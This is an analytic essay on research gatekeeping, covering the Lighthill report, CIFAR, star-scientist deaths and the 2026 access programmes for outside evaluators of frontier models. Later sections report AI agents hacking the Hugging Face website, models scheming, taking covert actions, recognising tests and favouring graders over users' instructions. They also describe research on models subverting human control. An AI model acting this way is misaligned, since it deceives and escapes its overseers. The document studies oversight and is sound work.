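None of these studies measures how concentrated the funding for safety research is. They give no amounts or funders' shares, so there is no funding figure to compare with the index of 0.204 for topics. Silva and Oduro cite Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, who describe safety researchers as a community with overlapping funding networks. Roytburg and Miller list separate funding streams among the things that keep safety and ethics apart. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh think private money and lobbying may be the main causes of the most bitter disputes between the two fields, but leave this for others to investigate.

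One could estimate who funds AI safety research from the acknowledgements in safety papers, as Gnewuch and Ruas did for AI papers in general. That would miss the salaries companies pay their own safety staff and grants to organisations that publish outside conferences, which could be a large part of the total. Counting funders also would not show whether funding narrows the field. Ten funders who all prefer interpretability would narrow it as much as one funder with that preference, while a single funder who deliberately supports unfashionable work could make it more varied. A useful study would therefore match funders to the topics they support.

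### Whether the popular topics deserve it

A topic can deserve a third of a field's papers. There is a good case for interpretability because a capable model might behave well during tests and badly afterwards, and examining its internals could reveal something that its answers do not. Red-teaming finds faults that developers can fix before the public encounters them. Safety research is also still a small field. If its 2,182 papers in six years were spread evenly over 19 topics, each topic would have about 19 papers a year, which might be too few for researchers to check and build on one another's work.

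These topics are also popular for reasons that have less to do with merit. Attacks on a chatbot produce a success rate, which is easy to report, and reviewers are used to judging papers by scores. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) analyses the papers cited in 37 reviews and surveys and argues that the field may reward attacks more than defences, though its evidence reflects what the review writers chose to cite. Silva and Oduro's counts of 422 papers on red-teaming and 124 on safeguards fit that argument, but if the 398 papers on alignment training are also counted as defence, there are more papers on defence than on attacks.

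Different studies need different kinds of access to a model, and open models are enough for a lot of interpretability and red-teaming. The topics of published safety research may therefore already partly reflect what outsiders were able to study. If so, a reviewer would be mistaken to treat the popular topics as the ones researchers consider most important.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) gives a reason to want more variety in safety research than in other AI research. Most AI research tries to improve average performance, but safety research has to rule out rare and severe failures, so a kind of failure that nobody tests for matters more than a slightly lower score. In Stirling's terms, diversity should have a high weight. Navaie also coded ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent check of its main claim, but he was the only coder,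 and new papers can seldom cite replications of their own results.

The argument for variety is strongest for topics that are plausibly important and need few resources to continue. Silva and Oduro's sample included two papers on controlling untrustworthy models and 761 on interpretability, so doubling the work on control would take almost nothing from interpretability.

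## How gatekeepers have shaped research: three cases

Publication counts are of little use for studying a *gatekeeper*, meaning any person or organisation whose refusal can stop a line of research, because the work a gatekeeper stops leaves no papers to count. History is more useful, if one can work out what would have happened otherwise. That is difficult for the two AI cases, a British funder's turn against part of the field in 1973 and a Canadian institute's support for neural networks from 2004, because each happened only once. A study of biomedical research after the deaths of leading scientists compares hundreds of cases, but biomedicine and AI work differently.

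### The Lighthill report

In the early 1970s Britain's Science Research Council (SRC) was getting more and more applications to study AI. According to John McCarthy's *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, the SRC was the main funder of scientific research in British universities, and its head, Brian Flowers, asked Sir James Lighthill to review the field. The SRC wanted an outsider, and Lighthill was a Cambridge mathematician famous for his work on fluids. He described his survey, dated July 1972, as a lay person's view after two months of reading and of talking or writing to researchers. The SRC published it with four replies in April 1973 as *Artificial intelligence* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973), now generally known as the *Lighthill Report*.

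The SRC called the survey independent, but it had reasons to hope for a particular answer. Researchers at Edinburgh were pressing it to buy the American computer that most of their US colleagues used, and the SRC was worried about costs. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) cites work by the historian Jon Agar showing that Lighthill received "quite a strong steer" about what the SRC expected him to find. It is not known how far this influenced him.

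Lighthill divided AI into three categories and judged each one separately.

| Category | Aim | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A: advanced automation | Replace people with machines for specific purposes, such as reading print, translating or proving theorems | Respectable progress, though less than people had hoped; best when tied to a practical problem |
| C: computer-based studies of the central nervous system | Model how brains and minds work, and compare the models with data | Useful, mainly to psychology; best when tied to psychology and neurobiology |
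| B: building robots, the "bridge" between A and C | Mimic human abilities, such as conversation or hand-eye coordination, in small artificial worlds | Failing to connect A and C; likely to lose prestige and then funding |

Lighthill generally attributed the disappointments to the *combinatorial explosion*. A program that chooses among ten options at every step faces a million possible sequences after six steps and a trillion after twelve. Programs coped only when programmers built in detailed human knowledge of the problem. The best chess programs played like experienced amateurs in English county clubs, and Lighthill gave most of the credit to the people who had written the formula for judging positions. He found the evidence on general-purpose programs "wholly discouraging".

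Lighthill considered one important counterexample, a program Terry Winograd had recently written that could converse in ordinary English about blocks on a table. He admired it but thought its main contribution was to the study of how people use language (category C). He also thought extending it to a wider subject would run into the combinatorial explosion again.

Some of his pessimism was justified. He reported a general view that nobody in the 20th century would develop a system able to learn from a large store of knowledge, and nothing like ChatGPT appeared until 2022. But he thought machine recognition of handwriting was completely out of reach, and neural networks were reading handwritten digits well by the 1990s.

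Lighthill's time limit may matter more to a funder than any single forecast. He refused to base present decisions on anything that might happen after 2000, because he considered such speculation too uncertain. That rule is reasonable for a council with a limited budget, but it excludes any idea that needs fifty years, and by Hooker's dates backpropagation took almost that long to go from invention to wide acceptance. It would be wrong to blame Lighthill's verdict on category B for the late arrival of deep learning, because he put neural networks in category C and saw a role for their more speculative theorists.

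### The replies and the money

Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, accepted Lighthill's three categories and the support for A and C, but argued that B should stand for basic research. Its purpose was to find out what mechanisms can produce intelligent behaviour and what principles they share, and he doubted that A and C could flourish without it. Lighthill had defined B as a bridge between A and C, which made a poor verdict more likely, because basic research can succeed without helping either of them. Much of the disagreement was therefore about what category B was for. Sutherland had an interest in the outcome, because Sussex and Edinburgh had the two main AI groups in the country.

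Roger Needham, Christopher Longuet-Higgins and Donald Michie wrote the other replies. In June 1973 Lighthill debated his findings with Michie, McCarthy and the psychologist Richard Gregory at the Royal Institution, for BBC television. In his report, Lighthill had urged the SRC to compare several informed views before deciding anything, and had warned that he was giving only his personal view. But the published version omitted everything he had written about particular British research, so the public debate could not cover the judgements most closely related to the grants.

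A common account is that the British government ended support for AI at most universities after the *Lighthill Report*. The introduction to the report's online edition describes a massive loss of confidence in AI among British academics and at the SRC, which lasted almost a decade, but adds that research continued. Both accounts could be true, because the government could have stopped funding most universities and still left the two main groups with some money. Lighthill made no costed recommendations and left decisions on projects to the SRC's boards and committees. Measuring the cut would require figures for the SRC's grants to each university before and after 1973, which neither account includes.

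The next attempt at a major British programme came in September 1982, at a meeting on "intelligent knowledge-based systems". The SRC, by then renamed the Science and Engineering Research Council, accepted the meeting's findings, and the work became part of a national computing effort called the Alvey Programme. The phrase "knowledge-based" suggests programs built around stored knowledge, the approach Lighthill had found to work, so the council may have returned to AI without changing its mind about category B.

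### How much did it matter that there was one main funder?

American funders also cut AI work in the 1970s, although they did not answer to Lighthill or the SRC. The disappointment was international. Lighthill cited a 1966 review by the US National Academy of Sciences, which had concluded that enormous spending on machine translation had produced very little of use, and wrote that reports from robotics centres around the world were "all disenchanting". British funding would therefore probably have declined somewhat even if there had been several funders.

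How much a second or third funder would have helped depends on whether they would have judged independently. Suppose that each of k funders rejects a line of work with probability q. With probability c they all follow the same opinion, and otherwise each decides alone. The chance that every one of them rejects the work is

P = cq + (1 − c)qᵏ

If the chance that a funder rejects the work, q, is 50%, four independent funders all reject it 6% of the time. If the chance that the funders share one opinion, c, is also 50%, they all reject it 28% of the time. If they always share an opinion, they all reject it 50% of the time, the same as a single funder. In the 1970s, c seems to have been high, since British and American funders were reading about the same failures.

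The SRC's dominance probably made the decline deeper or longer, because a British researcher whom it turned down had few other places to apply. But the history does not show how much difference this made. The United States is the obvious comparison, but it was richer and its military paid for much of the work. Lighthill thought this made American scientists less critical of one another in public, since they hoped that a united front would increase total funding. If he was right, American AI research had some protection from bad reviews as well as from dependence on a single funder, and the effects of the two are hard to separate.

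### Canada's support for neural networks

In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) started a programme on neural networks, when most AI researchers had little interest in them. According to CIFAR (2024), Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, David Fleet and others proposed it under the name Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception, and Hinton led it for ten years. The proposal aimed to understand how the brain learns to interpret what it sees and to build machines that learn in similar ways. These aims closely resemble the bridge between categories C and A that Lighthill had judged a failure thirty years earlier.

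Other early members included Yann LeCun in New York, Sue Becker, Terrence Sejnowski and Bruno Olshausen. *AI in Canada*, an informal online history, puts the programme's budget at roughly C$1 million a year, which should be read only as an order of magnitude. If the figure is right, the programme cost less per year than companies now pay a single top AI researcher. Split among just the seven members named here, it would come to about C$143,000 each, which might pay for a few students or some meetings but could not run a laboratory. Most of the funding for their research must have come from elsewhere.

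According to Research Money's *CIFAR adds four new programs to portfolio of international research teams*, CIFAR funds its programmes for five years at a time and renews most of them at least once. The money comes mainly from federal and provincial grants, with gifts from individuals, companies and foundations. If the same terms applied in 2004, CIFAR would have renewed Hinton's programme around 2009, three years before AlexNet's victory.

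CIFAR has a good claim to some of the credit. AlexNet came from the programme director's group in Toronto, and Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the Turing Award for developing deep learning. Farrow (2019), in *Turing Award honours CIFAR's 'pioneers of AI'*, writes that the three came together at CIFAR in 2004 and that their joint work led to a number of advances. But Farrow was writing for CIFAR, which benefits from the association, and the members' achievements don't show how much the programme contributed.

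Deep learning's success also depended on things that CIFAR did not supply, chiefly graphics chips and millions of labelled images. At least one group, Dan Cireșan and his colleagues in Switzerland, succeeded without being part of the programme. Deep learning would probably have succeeded without CIFAR, perhaps some years later and led by other people. The programme most plausibly helped by keeping a scattered group in contact and giving students a reason to think the subject had a future. That would be well worth C$10 million over ten years, but it is hard to test.

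The choice of case also makes CIFAR look better. Research Money calls the neural network programme CIFAR's most notable success, and people remember it for that reason. An assessment of small, early bets on unpopular ideas would have to include all the failures, at CIFAR and elsewhere, but few people write the history of those.

A few people made the decision at CIFAR, as at the SRC. But CIFAR could approve funding without anyone else's agreement, and a researcher it refused could still have applied to another funder. A small group can therefore make a field more varied if others remain free to choose differently. Its success can also narrow the field later, since the approach that CIFAR helped to sustain now dominates AI research.

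### What happens when a star scientist dies

The physicist Max Planck remarked that a new scientific truth triumphs because its opponents eventually die. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) tested a version of this claim on biomedical research in American universities. They identified 452 scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, out of 12,935 elite life scientists chosen for their funding, citations, patents or honours. The median age at death was 61, and 41% of the deaths were sudden.

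They defined small subfields around each star's own work, starting with every paper from the star's last five years that listed the star last, the position of the head of a laboratory. For each of these papers, they collected the papers that PubMed, the main database of medical research, rated as similar in content. This produced 3,076 subfields, which averaged 76 papers each at the time of the star's death. They compared these with 31,142 subfields built in the same way around 5,809 stars who had not died. The control papers matched the originals in journal and year and had similar numbers of authors and citations, and their stars were within five years of the age of the stars who died.

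Their model for the number of papers y in subfield i in year t is

E[yᵢₜ] = exp(β₀ + β₁ Afterᵢₜ + β₂ Afterᵢₜ × Deathᵢ + f(ageᵢₜ) + δₜ + γᵢ)

*After* is 1 in the years following the death, or following the matched date for a control subfield, and *Death* is 1 if the subfield lost its star. The last three terms adjust for the subfield's age, the calendar year and anything about the subfield that stays constant over time. β₂ is the effect of a death and corresponds to a change of 100 × (exp(β₂) − 1)%.

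Papers by the star's past co-authors fell by 20.7%, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. The co-authors had written only about 11% of the papers, so the total rose by an estimated 5.2%, which could be due to chance. Grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, followed the same pattern.

The extra papers came mostly from people who had done little or no work in the subfield before. They took up its mainstream questions but drew on newer work from elsewhere, and growth was concentrated in papers that cited nothing from the subfield. After a star's death, the number of papers by non-collaborators that ended up among the most-cited 1% rose by 38%, while the number in the least-cited quarter did not change significantly. This suggests that the star's presence had kept out useful work as well as routine work.

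### Control or deterrence?

Few of the stars had the formal power to block newcomers' grants and papers. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on the NIH panels that judge grant applications, and another three were journal editors. Excluding these six hardly changed the results. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the prospect of challenging a dominant figure was enough to put outsiders off.

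They inferred this deterrence without observing it directly, because they had ruled out two kinds of formal control and the newcomers arrived mainly after the deaths of the most eminent stars. Neither fact excludes influence that leaves no public record, such as anonymous reviews of a rival's paper, which an eminent scientist is presumably often asked to write even without being an editor.

Stars could also act through their colleagues. For each of several characteristics, Azoulay and colleagues split the subfields at the median and estimated the change in papers by non-collaborators in each half. The last three rows of the table cover only the more highly cited stars.

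| Characteristic | Change in papers, lower half | Change in papers, upper half |
|---|---|---|
| Star's citations | +3.7% | +13.3% |
| Star's NIH funding | +1.4% | +17.6% |
| Number of co-authors on NIH grant panels | +14.3% | −7.5% |
| Editorials by co-authors (a sign of being an editor) | +15.8% | +9.0% |
| Co-authors' share of the subfield's NIH funding | +19.0% | +8.8% |

Outsiders moved in less where the star's co-authors had power over grants or journals, so formal control did seem to matter, although the star seldom held it. The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. On a rough calculation that treats the two halves as separate samples, the gaps for the star's own funding and for grant panels are about twice their standard errors, and the other three are smaller. The grant-panel split is also very uneven, with only 1,552 of 16,890 subfields in the upper group, because few stars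 had any co-authors on the panels. Azoulay and colleagues present all these splits as correlations, since subfields with well-placed co-authors may differ in other ways.

With 452 deaths and a matched comparison group, the study is much better evidence of cause and effect than either the British or the Canadian history. Azoulay and colleagues measured who entered a subfield after a star's death and which ideas they brought, and found that the subfield became more open to new ideas. The newcomers published no more in total than before, so their papers in the star's subfield partly replaced work they would have done elsewhere. The study did not calculate how diverse biomedical research was as a whole, so the effect of a death on the variety of the whole field is unknown.

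Azoulay and colleagues do not say that star scientists did more harm than good, and they decline to draw policy conclusions. Gatekeeping may help a young field by letting people build on shared methods, and the chance to lead a field may encourage scientists to take risks.

Azoulay and colleagues are also cautious about extending their findings to other kinds of research. Most biomedical scientists can start work in a neighbouring subfield without anyone's permission, so a star scientist's death removes the main obstacle. Where research depends on expensive, specialised equipment, as it does with frontier models, they expect the rules of access to favour insiders even after a leader dies. Their nearest test compared subfields that rely heavily on large clinical trials, about a tenth of the total, with the rest. The estimated effects were similar in size, but the sample was too small for them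 to be confident of this. Clinical trials are also an imperfect stand-in for equipment with a single owner.

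## Who chooses the safety questions studied on frontier models in 2026

Anyone can query the public version of a closed frontier model, but almost any deeper study needs the developer's agreement. In December 2026, developers still made most of these decisions, each for its own models. Government institutes and a few evaluation groups chose some of the questions, within limits the developers had accepted.

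### Free credits for researchers who apply

Anthropic and OpenAI both give free API credits to outside researchers whose applications they accept. The API is the interface through which a program sends text to a model and receives its answers. According to Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026), the company's credits support work on safety and alignment topics "that we consider high priority". Applicants describe their team and topic, and Anthropic decides which topics have priority. OpenAI invites a wider range of subjects, including responsible deployment, AI's effects on society and ways to reduce its risks. It is especially interested in researchers with little money or institutional support. OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program application* requires applicants to state their research question and how they would use the company's products.

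A study of discriminatory filters would easily fit OpenAI's description, but whether it would fit Anthropic's depends on the company's priorities at the time. A refusal from either programme rarely ends a project, because the credits mostly pay for models that any customer can use. Anthropic said in 2025 that its programme was high-volume and could not offer nonpublic or experimental models. The two programmes therefore have little control over which questions get studied, and they probably add some variety by supporting people who could not otherwise afford the work.

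Closer collaboration gives the company more influence over the research questions. When Anthropic announced a fellowship in 2024, it planned to fund 10 to 15 people for six months of full-time safety research and match each with a mentor on its staff. Its example areas were adversarial robustness, tests for dangerous capabilities and scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise systems that may outperform them). Anthropic hoped to speed up work on its own priorities and bring in diverse perspectives. These aims can conflict, because a fellow whose idea interests none of the mentors would be hard to match with one.

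### Tests before release

Companies also invite specialists to test unreleased models. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), some outside groups run their own tests, others review OpenAI's methods, and subject experts try the model on tasks from their field. For GPT-5, the tests covered long autonomous tasks, scheming, deception, laboratory planning and offensive hacking. OpenAI describes this as open-ended testing in which outside teams apply their own methods, but OpenAI still arranges the collaborations and names the risk areas.

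OpenAI's testers sign confidentiality agreements, and the company reviews what they write for confidentiality and accuracy before they publish. One contract excerpt released by OpenAI treats the outputs of unreleased models as confidential and requires written approval before any publication. Another lifts that confidentiality for noncommercial research on publicly available versions, so a tester doing such research would not need consent to publish a fault that also appeared in the released version. OpenAI offers to pay all its testers, though some decline, and says that payment never depends on the results.

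METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, used similar terms for a survey of several companies. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participant shared its most capable internal models and their unedited written reasoning, then approved which private information METR could disclose. The survey covers each company as a whole, so METR can report findings without waiting for a product launch.

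Some abilities stay restricted after a model is released. In September 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI had limited the full cyber capabilities of GPT-6 Astra to a small group of testers. Outsiders without that access can study whether the public version refuses a dangerous request, but they cannot measure what the model could do if it complied. The groups that tested GPT-5's hacking and biological abilities could study both questions because they had versions with and without safeguards.

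### Government institutes

The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test models under voluntary agreements with developers. Their published work concentrates on national security. In 2024, when CAISI had a different name, the two institutes jointly tested an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* reports that they examined its abilities in biology, hacking and software. The model completed 90% of the hacking tasks for non-experts and 36% of those at apprentice level. The American institute published the results itself.

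OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a project that gave the testers more room to explore. CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer. Its team first thought an attacker could not exploit them. After further analysis, the team combined them with a way of hijacking AI agents to build an attack that worked about half the time. A team with a fixed list of tests might have stopped at the first conclusion.

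The British institute depends on foreign companies and, it seems, on a foreign government. In September 2026 it published a letter saying that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to the company's Mythos 5.1 model. That month there were reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was complete. In October, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but did not name them all. He added that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" had to be realistic about how long any arrangement would last.

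### The promise of employee-like access

Testing a finished model shortly before release leaves many of safety researchers' questions unanswered. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks could arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release, and that many risks depend as much on the company's monitoring and procedures as on the model. It proposes *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside a company with roughly the same access as its staff.

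Anthropic promised such evaluators on 12 September 2026, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match it with "employee-like access". Six days later more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want evaluators to have editorial control, protection from retaliation and the same access as a company's highly privileged staff. Of the five conditions, the one that bears most directly on the diversity of questions is that each company should embed several organisations covering a range of risks and let them publish their disagreements.

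The companies' first offers were apparently much more restrictive. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, citing people familiar with the talks, reports that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. One measure under discussion would have prevented evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Few groups have the necessary skills, so this rule could leave some questions unstudied at one company because the people best able to study them were working at the other.

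On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started giving METR access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets requirements for evaluators, including expertise in testing frontier models and independence, which rules out holding shares in Anthropic. The requirements don't specify which questions evaluators may study. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three levels of access.

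| Level | Access | Publication | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A narrowly defined investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of a risk report |
| Second | More information | Without approval, though Anthropic may redact and evaluators may object in public | None named |
| Third | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Much as at the second level | Six METR employees |

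Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, which makes the third level the strongest arrangement any of these companies has announced. SecureBio, by contrast, has something to lose by displeasing Anthropic, which said it would consider widening the group's access and publication rights after the review.

This pressure has affected at least one investigation. In the summer, METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, investigated how OpenAI's agents had hacked the Hugging Face website. The Indian Express reports that the investigators planned to spend two days on site but spent six over three visits, and that they received a fuller set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. But they also said that their decisions about drafting, editing and redaction were influenced by a wish not to deter companies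 from inviting evaluators after serious incidents. The investigators thus acknowledged an effect similar to one that Azoulay and colleagues could only infer, that outsiders hold back around powerful scientists.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI followed on 16 November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to the company's announcement, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), this first phase focuses on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. OpenAI thus chose both the groups and the general subject.

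Within that subject, the assessors' freedom varies. METR studies misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning so far, and may set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, a company that analyses the internals of models, helps monitor and debug training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) gives a team of six people four months to answer four questions:

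- whether training rewards models for subverting human control
- whether tests can provoke subversion
- whether it happens during internal use
- whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it

Apollo can publish its conclusions and explain what it could not assess. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence, but may not request removals merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

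Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports further restrictions. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that none of the four groups could read the company's internal messages and that only two seemed to be allowed to talk to employees at all. She thinks interviews matter because employees can tell investigators what they are missing. The approved list therefore limits the questions assessors can ask as well as the answers they can get, since an outsider may not know to ask about a problem until an employee mentions it. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to people not on the list, that no industry standard for such work exists yet,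 and that it expected to deepen these relationships.

By early December the gap between the pledged and actual access was in open dispute. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Researchers at Nightingale thought Apollo might be unable to reach a definite result. Transluce also said its access fell short of an employee's. Unless this changes before the four months are over, Apollo may lack the access to answer the four good questions it published.

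### Different from the topics at conferences

Most of the work described here concerns scheming, dangerous capabilities and biological risks, subjects that Silva and Oduro found to be almost absent from leading conferences. For now, the companies' choices may therefore be making safety research as a whole more varied.

But almost all of this work concerns catastrophic misuse or loss of control. None of OpenAI's four assessors is studying discrimination, misinformation or the effects of chatbots on users, and METR's and SecureBio's work at Anthropic does not centre on these subjects either. OpenAI takes advice on mental health from a network of physicians and a council on well-being, but these bodies do not investigate the company. METR also works inside both companies, so a weakness in its methods could affect what the public learns about each.

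### What each kind of access allows

A company influences research through the access it provides, even if it has no opinion about the proposal, much as the available chips influence which ideas succeed in the hardware lottery.

*Text-only access* lets researchers test a model's behaviour. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's publicly released models. OpenAI examined whether Anthropic's models followed instructions in the right order of priority, resisted attempts to bypass their safeguards, invented facts or schemed. Researchers can run similar tests on open-weight models without permission, but the results describe only the model tested. Results can also mislead if a model recognises that it is being tested.

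Researchers who are allowed to retrain a model can test whether a proposed remedy works. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes an experiment with Apollo that trained models to read and reason about rules against scheming before acting. In tests, the rate of covert actions, in which a model withholds or distorts relevant information, fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. OpenAI warns that some of the improvement may come from the models getting better at recognising tests. Others could try the same method on an open-weight model, but only OpenAI could authorise it for o3.

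*Access to internals* means having a model's weights, or tools that show what happens inside the network as it works. Goodfire's assignment at OpenAI is an example, though its results are still to come. Researchers can do the same kind of analysis on open-weight models, and methods developed on them may later help with closed ones. Cost can be as much of an obstacle as permission. Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models, it retrained them to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. It asked outsiders to review its methods rather than repeat the experiment, because few organisations outside the largest laboratories had the necessary equipment. Their comments led to changes in the final procedure.

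Researchers can use training records and saved intermediate versions of a model to see how a behaviour developed. Apollo reports that, in its earlier work with OpenAI, models could increasingly favour the preferences of whatever graded them over users' instructions as reinforcement learning progressed. Researchers could not see that trend from the finished model alone. For this kind of study, an open model can replace a closed one only if its developer also releases the intermediate versions, and most open-weight releases contain only the final weights.

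*Usage logs* record what happens outside tests. Answering Apollo's question about subversion during internal use requires OpenAI's monitoring records. Studying how the public uses a chatbot would require customers' conversations. Anthropic withholds these even from METR, and the evaluators accepted in their own letter that companies may protect them. There are good privacy reasons for this, but even the most generous access so far does not include the deployment data that Strauss and colleagues called for. Open-weight models are a poor substitute because many people run them on their own machines, where nobody collects the logs. Chatbot Arena's published conversations help a little, though its visitors are not typical users.

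Access rules therefore narrow some areas of research more than others. Refusing researchers access most affects questions about one company's training, monitoring or customers, and least affects tests of behaviour and general methods of studying models' internals.

### No record of refusals

No access programme appears to publish its applications and refusals by topic. The few chosen evaluators are publicly known, but without a record of the proposals that companies turned down, nobody can currently measure how the programmes affect the diversity of safety research.

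If a programme published the topics of its applications and accepted projects, a simple first test would be to compare how concentrated each group is. Suppose 100 applications fall into four topics in the proportions 40, 30, 20 and 10, and the company accepts 20, split 14, 4, 2 and 0. The concentration index (the sum of the squared shares) rises from 0.30 for the applications to 0.54 for the accepted projects. Choosing 20 at random would give about 0.33 on average, since small samples look more concentrated. Favouritism could explain the rest of the increase, but so could the largest topic having attracted the best proposals.

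Reviewers' scores would help to tell these apart. If an access programme published them, as ICLR does, researchers could see whether proposals with equal scores were accepted at different rates depending on their topic, and what happened to the refused ones. The published record would still leave out people who never applied because they expected a refusal.

### Proposals for a single body

None of the main plans published in the autumn of 2026 would have a single national or international body decide who may study all frontier models and which questions they may study. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which several AI companies signed in September, includes independent evaluation among its four measures but, according to The Indian Express, does not specify how the evaluations should work. Anthropic and OpenAI each want to choose their own evaluators. In their letter, the evaluators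 ask for several evaluation organisations at every company, under codified and enforced standards, and for wider access for other independent researchers. Enforcing those standards could require a common body, but a body that enforced only minimum terms would not need to approve research questions.

Other developments point towards central control, though nobody has formally proposed it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* proposes vetting that someone would have to carry out. If the reports about the White House and the British institute are accurate, the US government has already tried to decide when another country's testers could see American models. Its review would then come before everyone else's, even though each company kept its own programme.

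## What the findings imply for a single access body

None of the evidence on narrowing or gatekeepers comes from access decisions, so any conclusion about an access body is an inference from other kinds of decision. The table compares the cases by who made the decisions, what those people had in common and what happened to diversity.

| Case | Who decided | What they shared | What happened to diversity |
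|---|---|---|---|
| AI preprints up to 2020 | Thousands of authors | Deep learning tools and a few prominent employers | Rose after 2012, levelled off around 2017 on most measures |
| The hardware lottery | Many research groups | Graphics chips and the software tuned for them | Ideas that suited the chips won, and some others had no proper trial |
| Benchmarks after 2012 | Reviewers at many conferences | Accuracy scores on the same tests | Older methods kept their number of papers but lost share |
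| American AI before 1985 | One dominant funder, DARPA | Few conditions on grants | Laboratories with rival ideas of AI coexisted |
| British AI after 1973 | One main funder | One commissioned review | Support fell, by an unknown amount |
| Neural networks in Canada from 2004 | One small funder among many | A minority view of how machines could learn | An unpopular approach kept some support |
| Star scientists in biomedicine | One eminent scientist in each subfield, with allies | Ties to the star | Outsiders published 8.6% more in the subfield after the star's death |

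AI research concentrated on deep learning, and then on language models, without any single gatekeeper. Thousands of researchers made their own choices, but they used the same chips, reported scores on the same tests and often hoped to work for the same few companies. American AI research was varied while DARPA, its dominant funder, attached few conditions to its money, but speech recognition converged on one method once the agency awarded grants by a single score. The evidence is therefore at least as strong a reason to avoid shared criteria as to avoid a single decider.

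The table is not strong evidence. Its first three rows describe overlapping parts of the same episode, so they are not independent, and historians tend to write about funders whose decisions turned out to matter.

A single access body would also differ from research fashion, because its refusal could stop a project altogether. A researcher who ignored deep learning in 2015 might have lost status and funding, but could still publish on other topics.

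### How often several bodies would all refuse

The formula for research funders in the 1970s also works for access bodies. If q is the chance that each of k bodies refuses a certain type of question, and c is the chance that they all follow one opinion, the chance that every one of them refuses it is

P = cq + (1 − c)qᵏ

More bodies also means more chances for someone to approve a project that ought to be refused, such as one that would leak dangerous capabilities. If each body wrongly approves such a project with probability r, the chance that at least one does so is

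A = cr + (1 − c)(1 − (1 − r)ᵏ)

The table gives both chances for three bodies, with q at 0.6 and r at 0.05. These values are invented.

| Chance that all three follow one opinion (c) | All three refuse the neglected question | At least one approves the dangerous project |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 41% | 10% |
| 1 | 60% | 5% |

The last row is also the result for a single body. Three independent bodies are much better than one for neglected questions, but almost three times as likely to let a dangerous project through. The choice between one body and several is therefore a trade-off between neglecting questions and approving dangerous projects, unless separate people can judge how dangerous a project is and how interesting it is.

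Adding bodies helps less and less if they tend to agree. With c at 0.5, the chance that they all refuse can't fall below 30%, however many there are. Going from three bodies to ten would lower it from 41% to just over 30%, and keeping three but halving c to 0.25 would lower it almost as much, to 31%. A single body that refused such questions 40% of the time instead of 60% would do as well as three bodies with c at 0.5.

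*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) studies programs that classify cases, and distinguishes errors that come from chance in the program from errors that come from the data. Running a program again may correct a chance error, but if the data contain no examples of a certain kind of case, every program trained on them is likely to fail on it. Reviewers who have all read the same literature have a similar problem. If 1% of worthwhile proposals concern a certain type of failure, a record of 100 past proposals would contain no example of it 37% of the time, and a record of 300 would still miss it 5% of the time. Asking more people who learned from the same record wouldn't help much, but asking someone who learned from a different one might.

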